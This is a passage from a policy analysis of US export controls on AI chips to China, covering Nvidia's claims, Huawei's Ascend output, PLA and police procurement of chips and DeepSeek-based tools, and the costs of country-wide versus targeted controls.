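Nvidia gave the same reply in January 2026, when Moolenaar accused it of having helped DeepSeek, and in June, after WireScreen published its study of PLA purchases. Nvidia said China has "more than enough domestic chips" for all its military applications, "with millions to spare", and that it would make as little sense for the PLA to depend on American technology as for the American military to depend on Chinese technology.

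McFaul and Bresnick, of CSET, answer that PLA units keep asking for American chips, including controlled ones. But they concede that their documents don't show how widely the PLA uses these chips.

Nvidia's claim is about what the PLA as a whole could manage with, while CSET's evidence is about what particular units wanted. A unit may ask for Nvidia chips because its engineers wrote their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips, and rewriting them would take months. The Cyberspace Force unit that wanted to run hashcat had a similar reason, since hashcat's developers wrote it for general-purpose graphics processors, whereas Huawei designs its Ascend chips mainly for neural networks. Such requests show that American chips are useful to the PLA, but not that it couldn't manage without them.

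Some officials describe the PLA as dependent on American AI chips. The FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that the Pentagon's annual study of China's military found the PLA still relies on them. The Pentagon may have classified evidence for this, but the public procurement records don't establish it.

### Huawei's output and military orders for Chinese chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would together have the processing power of about 880,000 H100s. That is more than Epoch's median estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China through 2025, but less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will produce in 2026.

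Nvidia's claim that there are "millions to spare" is therefore hard to defend. Huawei's output over two years comes to 2.3 million chips, and although other Chinese companies make additional chips, nothing suggests that millions are unused. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admits supply can't keep up with demand. A weaker version of Nvidia's claim is much more believable. The Chinese government can give the military priority, and the PLA's known requests are tiny compared with 1.5 million chips a year.

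Some of these chips are only partly domestic. Epoch estimates that about 510,000 of the 2026 chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and it expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. American controls on memory therefore limit the supply of China's domestic chips, even though those chips are supposed to make American controls irrelevant.

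The PLA buys Chinese AI hardware. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes 100 Trust, a private company in Shanxi province that builds its computing equipment mainly around Huawei's processors and Ascend chips. The company has won contracts worth tens of millions of yuan to supply AI hardware to the PLA and other defense bodies. Cheung told Reuters that the PLA was shifting toward Chinese-made hardware. Reuters could not confirm the shift independently but did find PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips (Taipei Times, 2025).

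These contracts support Nvidia's position better than its production claim does, though nobody has published a count of the Ascend chips the PLA has bought. There is even less evidence about the police. Researchers have described how some forces use Chinese AI models, but not which chips the models run on.

### How DeepSeek's models reach the PLA and the police

A security service can also benefit from American chips without acquiring one. A commercial company trains a model on them and publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces. A contractor then downloads the weights, installs the model on whatever servers it has and sells the finished system to a military unit, without any listed body receiving a chip.

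A thorough customer check would probably have cleared DeepSeek when Nvidia was working with it. According to Nvidia records that Moolenaar obtained, DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, equivalent to 2,000 chips running for about 58 days. Nvidia had sold the H800 lawfully in China until late 2023, and its engineers helped DeepSeek use the chips efficiently. Moolenaar himself accepts that there was no public sign of military use at the time and that Nvidia treated DeepSeek as "a legitimate commercial partner".

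Military customers came later. Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 in which the PLA explicitly sought tools based on DeepSeek's models. Taiwan News reports that Reuters counted about a dozen such tenders from PLA-affiliated organizations that year but could not verify all the ones Cheung had seen. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province wanted a range for practicing cyberattacks that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent penetration" of networks. Recorded Future (2025) reports that a defense contractor claims to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analyzing open-source intelligence. This claim is weaker evidence than an award notice because a contractor has reason to exaggerate.

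Police forces use the models too, mostly in pilot projects. Officers have tried using DeepSeek to combine case data, write incident reports and analyze faces, vehicles and crowds in surveillance video. Cheung and Lau draw much of this from Chinese police journals, whose contributors may describe hoped-for uses as if they already worked. Cheung and Lau conclude that local bureaus still rely heavily on manpower and use DeepSeek mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

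Only a control on the company that trains the model can affect this route, and only before training finishes, because no chip control can withdraw the weights once DeepSeek has published them. This is the strongest argument for country-wide control, because it doesn't depend on catching anyone. The Wire China cites Epoch AI research on 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, which found that developers had trained more than 90 percent of them on Western hardware.

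The link may be weakening. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train a later model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, relays claims that DeepSeek has since relied on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer. Chinese developers also reportedly train models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation, which chip controls don't prevent.

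Better models would help some users more than others. A police officer can already draft an incident report with a model that anyone can download. A military cyber unit looking for unknown weaknesses in a network would gain much more from the next generation of models.

### How many chips a police bureau would need

Suppose a large city's public security bureau wants to search 10,000 hours of recorded speech a day, which is 100,000 calls of six minutes each. A speech recognition model turns the recordings into text. A language model with 70 billion parameters then reads each transcript and writes a short summary for an officer.

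If one H200 can transcribe 100 hours of speech in an hour, it could transcribe 2,400 hours in a day, and the bureau would need five chips for transcription.

An hour of Chinese speech is roughly 10,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, so the bureau would produce 100 million tokens a day. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. For this model that is 140 billion operations per token, or 1.4 × 10¹⁹ a day. Two H200s have enough memory for the model and its working data. At 40 percent of their peak speed they perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so they would process the day's transcripts in about five hours. If each summary is 200 tokens long and the pair generates 1,000 tokens a second, the summaries would take another five and a half hours.

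Seven chips can therefore do the work, and a single server holds eight. The assumptions are rough, and poor recordings or repeated readings would raise the number of chips needed. But even 70 chips, ten times as many, would be less than a tenth of the roughly 760 H200s at which the November 2026 rule on data centers takes effect. By contrast, training DeepSeek-V3 on eight H800s would have taken about 40 years.

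A control designed to limit large training clusters will hardly affect a buyer like this. *Two Loops*, a paper by staff of the US-China Commission (USCC), similarly says that American chip controls mainly target the training of leading models and suit deployment poorly. Its argument concerns factories and robots, but it applies equally to a police bureau.

The estimate also supports Nvidia's argument. According to Epoch, Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 and similar memory speed, so the bureau could probably do the same job with about sixteen of them if its software runs on them. Sixteen for each of China's 2,800 county-level divisions would be 44,800 chips, or 3 percent of Huawei's 2026 output, and most counties have far fewer recordings to search. American chips are therefore a convenience for routine police work. They matter more to a military laboratory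 that runs simulations written for CUDA, or to a company training a new model.

### How well each kind of control has worked

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites, has been on the Entity List since 2001. According to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, its management school bought two H200s in October 2026 from a little-known supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $130,000). Its cybersecurity school had already awarded two contracts in January for seven months' access to servers with eight H200s each, to train AI models. Each contract cost about half as much as the two chips.

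Being on the list for twenty-five years evidently did not stop the university from getting these chips. But the case doesn't show that a country-wide control would have worked better, because the H200 has required a license for every Chinese buyer since Nvidia released it. The servers rented in January almost certainly held smuggled chips, since licensed exports were still minimal in July. The two bought in October might also have been smuggled, or an approved Chinese company might have resold them. The records don't show which, and licensed sales will make this kind of uncertainty more common.

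The price suggests that the controls still have some effect. The university paid about $65,000 per chip, while Epoch puts Nvidia's newer and much more powerful B300 at roughly $40,000. A military university can afford the difference for two chips, but an AI company that wants 50,000 would find it much harder to pay.

Country-wide controls appear to work better than targeting named users at limiting China's total computing power. In its November 2026 annual report, the US-China Commission called China's shortfall in computing power "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls" (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). Nvidia says the controls have effectively shut it out of China's AI data centers. Yet a Reuters review found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips (AsiaOne, 2026, *China seeks advanced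 Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*). A national shortfall may also have little effect on the security services if the state gives them priority.

Benson and Goldstein found more direct evidence about surveillance in leaked files from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. Geedge's researchers wanted language models to combine people's movements, browsing and social ties and to predict who might become "harmful". In 2024 they discussed "GPU limitations", then turned toward older methods based on fixed databases and looked for ways to get more out of their existing A800 chips. Benson and Goldstein think the shortage slowed the researchers down.

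This is one company, the files end in 2024, and the researchers may have had other reasons to prefer a simpler method. Still, the case illustrates an advantage of country-wide control, which is that a general shortage can affect a surveillance company even if BIS doesn't know about it.

The commercial case against country-wide control has also weakened. Huang wants to keep Chinese customers reliant on American chips, but when Washington relaxed the H200 rules and Chinese firms placed large orders, Beijing blocked the orders, partly to speed up the development of domestic chips. Selling more American chips can't keep China reliant on them, because its government is determined to end that reliance. The controls do help Huawei somewhat, though. Epoch points out that they push Chinese developers onto Ascend chips, and that the problems these developers run into could help Huawei improve its software.

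### What targeting costs

Targeted control depends on attributing purchases correctly, and some errors would hurt civilian buyers. C4ADS, for example, flags a face recognition server that Minzu University of China, which serves ethnic minorities, bought for "smart" classrooms. The purchase is worrying because Chinese authorities have used face recognition against minorities, but universities also use such systems to take attendance, and the contract alone doesn't show how this one was used. A regulator that refused every sale of this kind would block much of the civilian trade that targeting is supposed to protect.

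Other errors would let chips through. McFaul and colleagues found that some research institutions without well-documented defense ties had won contracts to supply the PLA with AI products that have clear military uses. An exporter that relied on lists and known affiliations would have mistaken them for civilian customers.

Listing is also slow, because BIS must find a buyer before listing it, and buyers adapt in the meantime. Costello told The New York Times that the PLA took about a year to adjust to the chip controls by lowering some of its technical requirements and buying through channels that hid its role. If other listings take as long as Sitonholy's did, BIS will often list suppliers that the PLA no longer needs.

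Some of the PLA's new channels for obtaining computing power leave little evidence. According to WireScreen, the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera, a commercial computing company, a 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) contract for GPU time. Military users can send their work to Paratera's data center as ordinary computing jobs. To stop this by targeting named users, BIS would have to restrict Paratera, which presumably has many civilian customers too.

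Exposing buyers may also lead them to stop publishing their purchases. WireScreen reports that military procurement notices became more obscure after the controls, and Chinese authorities have restricted foreign access to company data partly in response to American research. The evidence is mixed, though, since Northwestern Polytechnical posted its H200 purchase on its own website after 25 years on the Entity List. A PLA intelligence unit or an MSS front would have much more reason to hide its purchases. If such buyers stopped publishing, targeted controls would weaken more than country-wide controls, which don't depend on identifying buyers.
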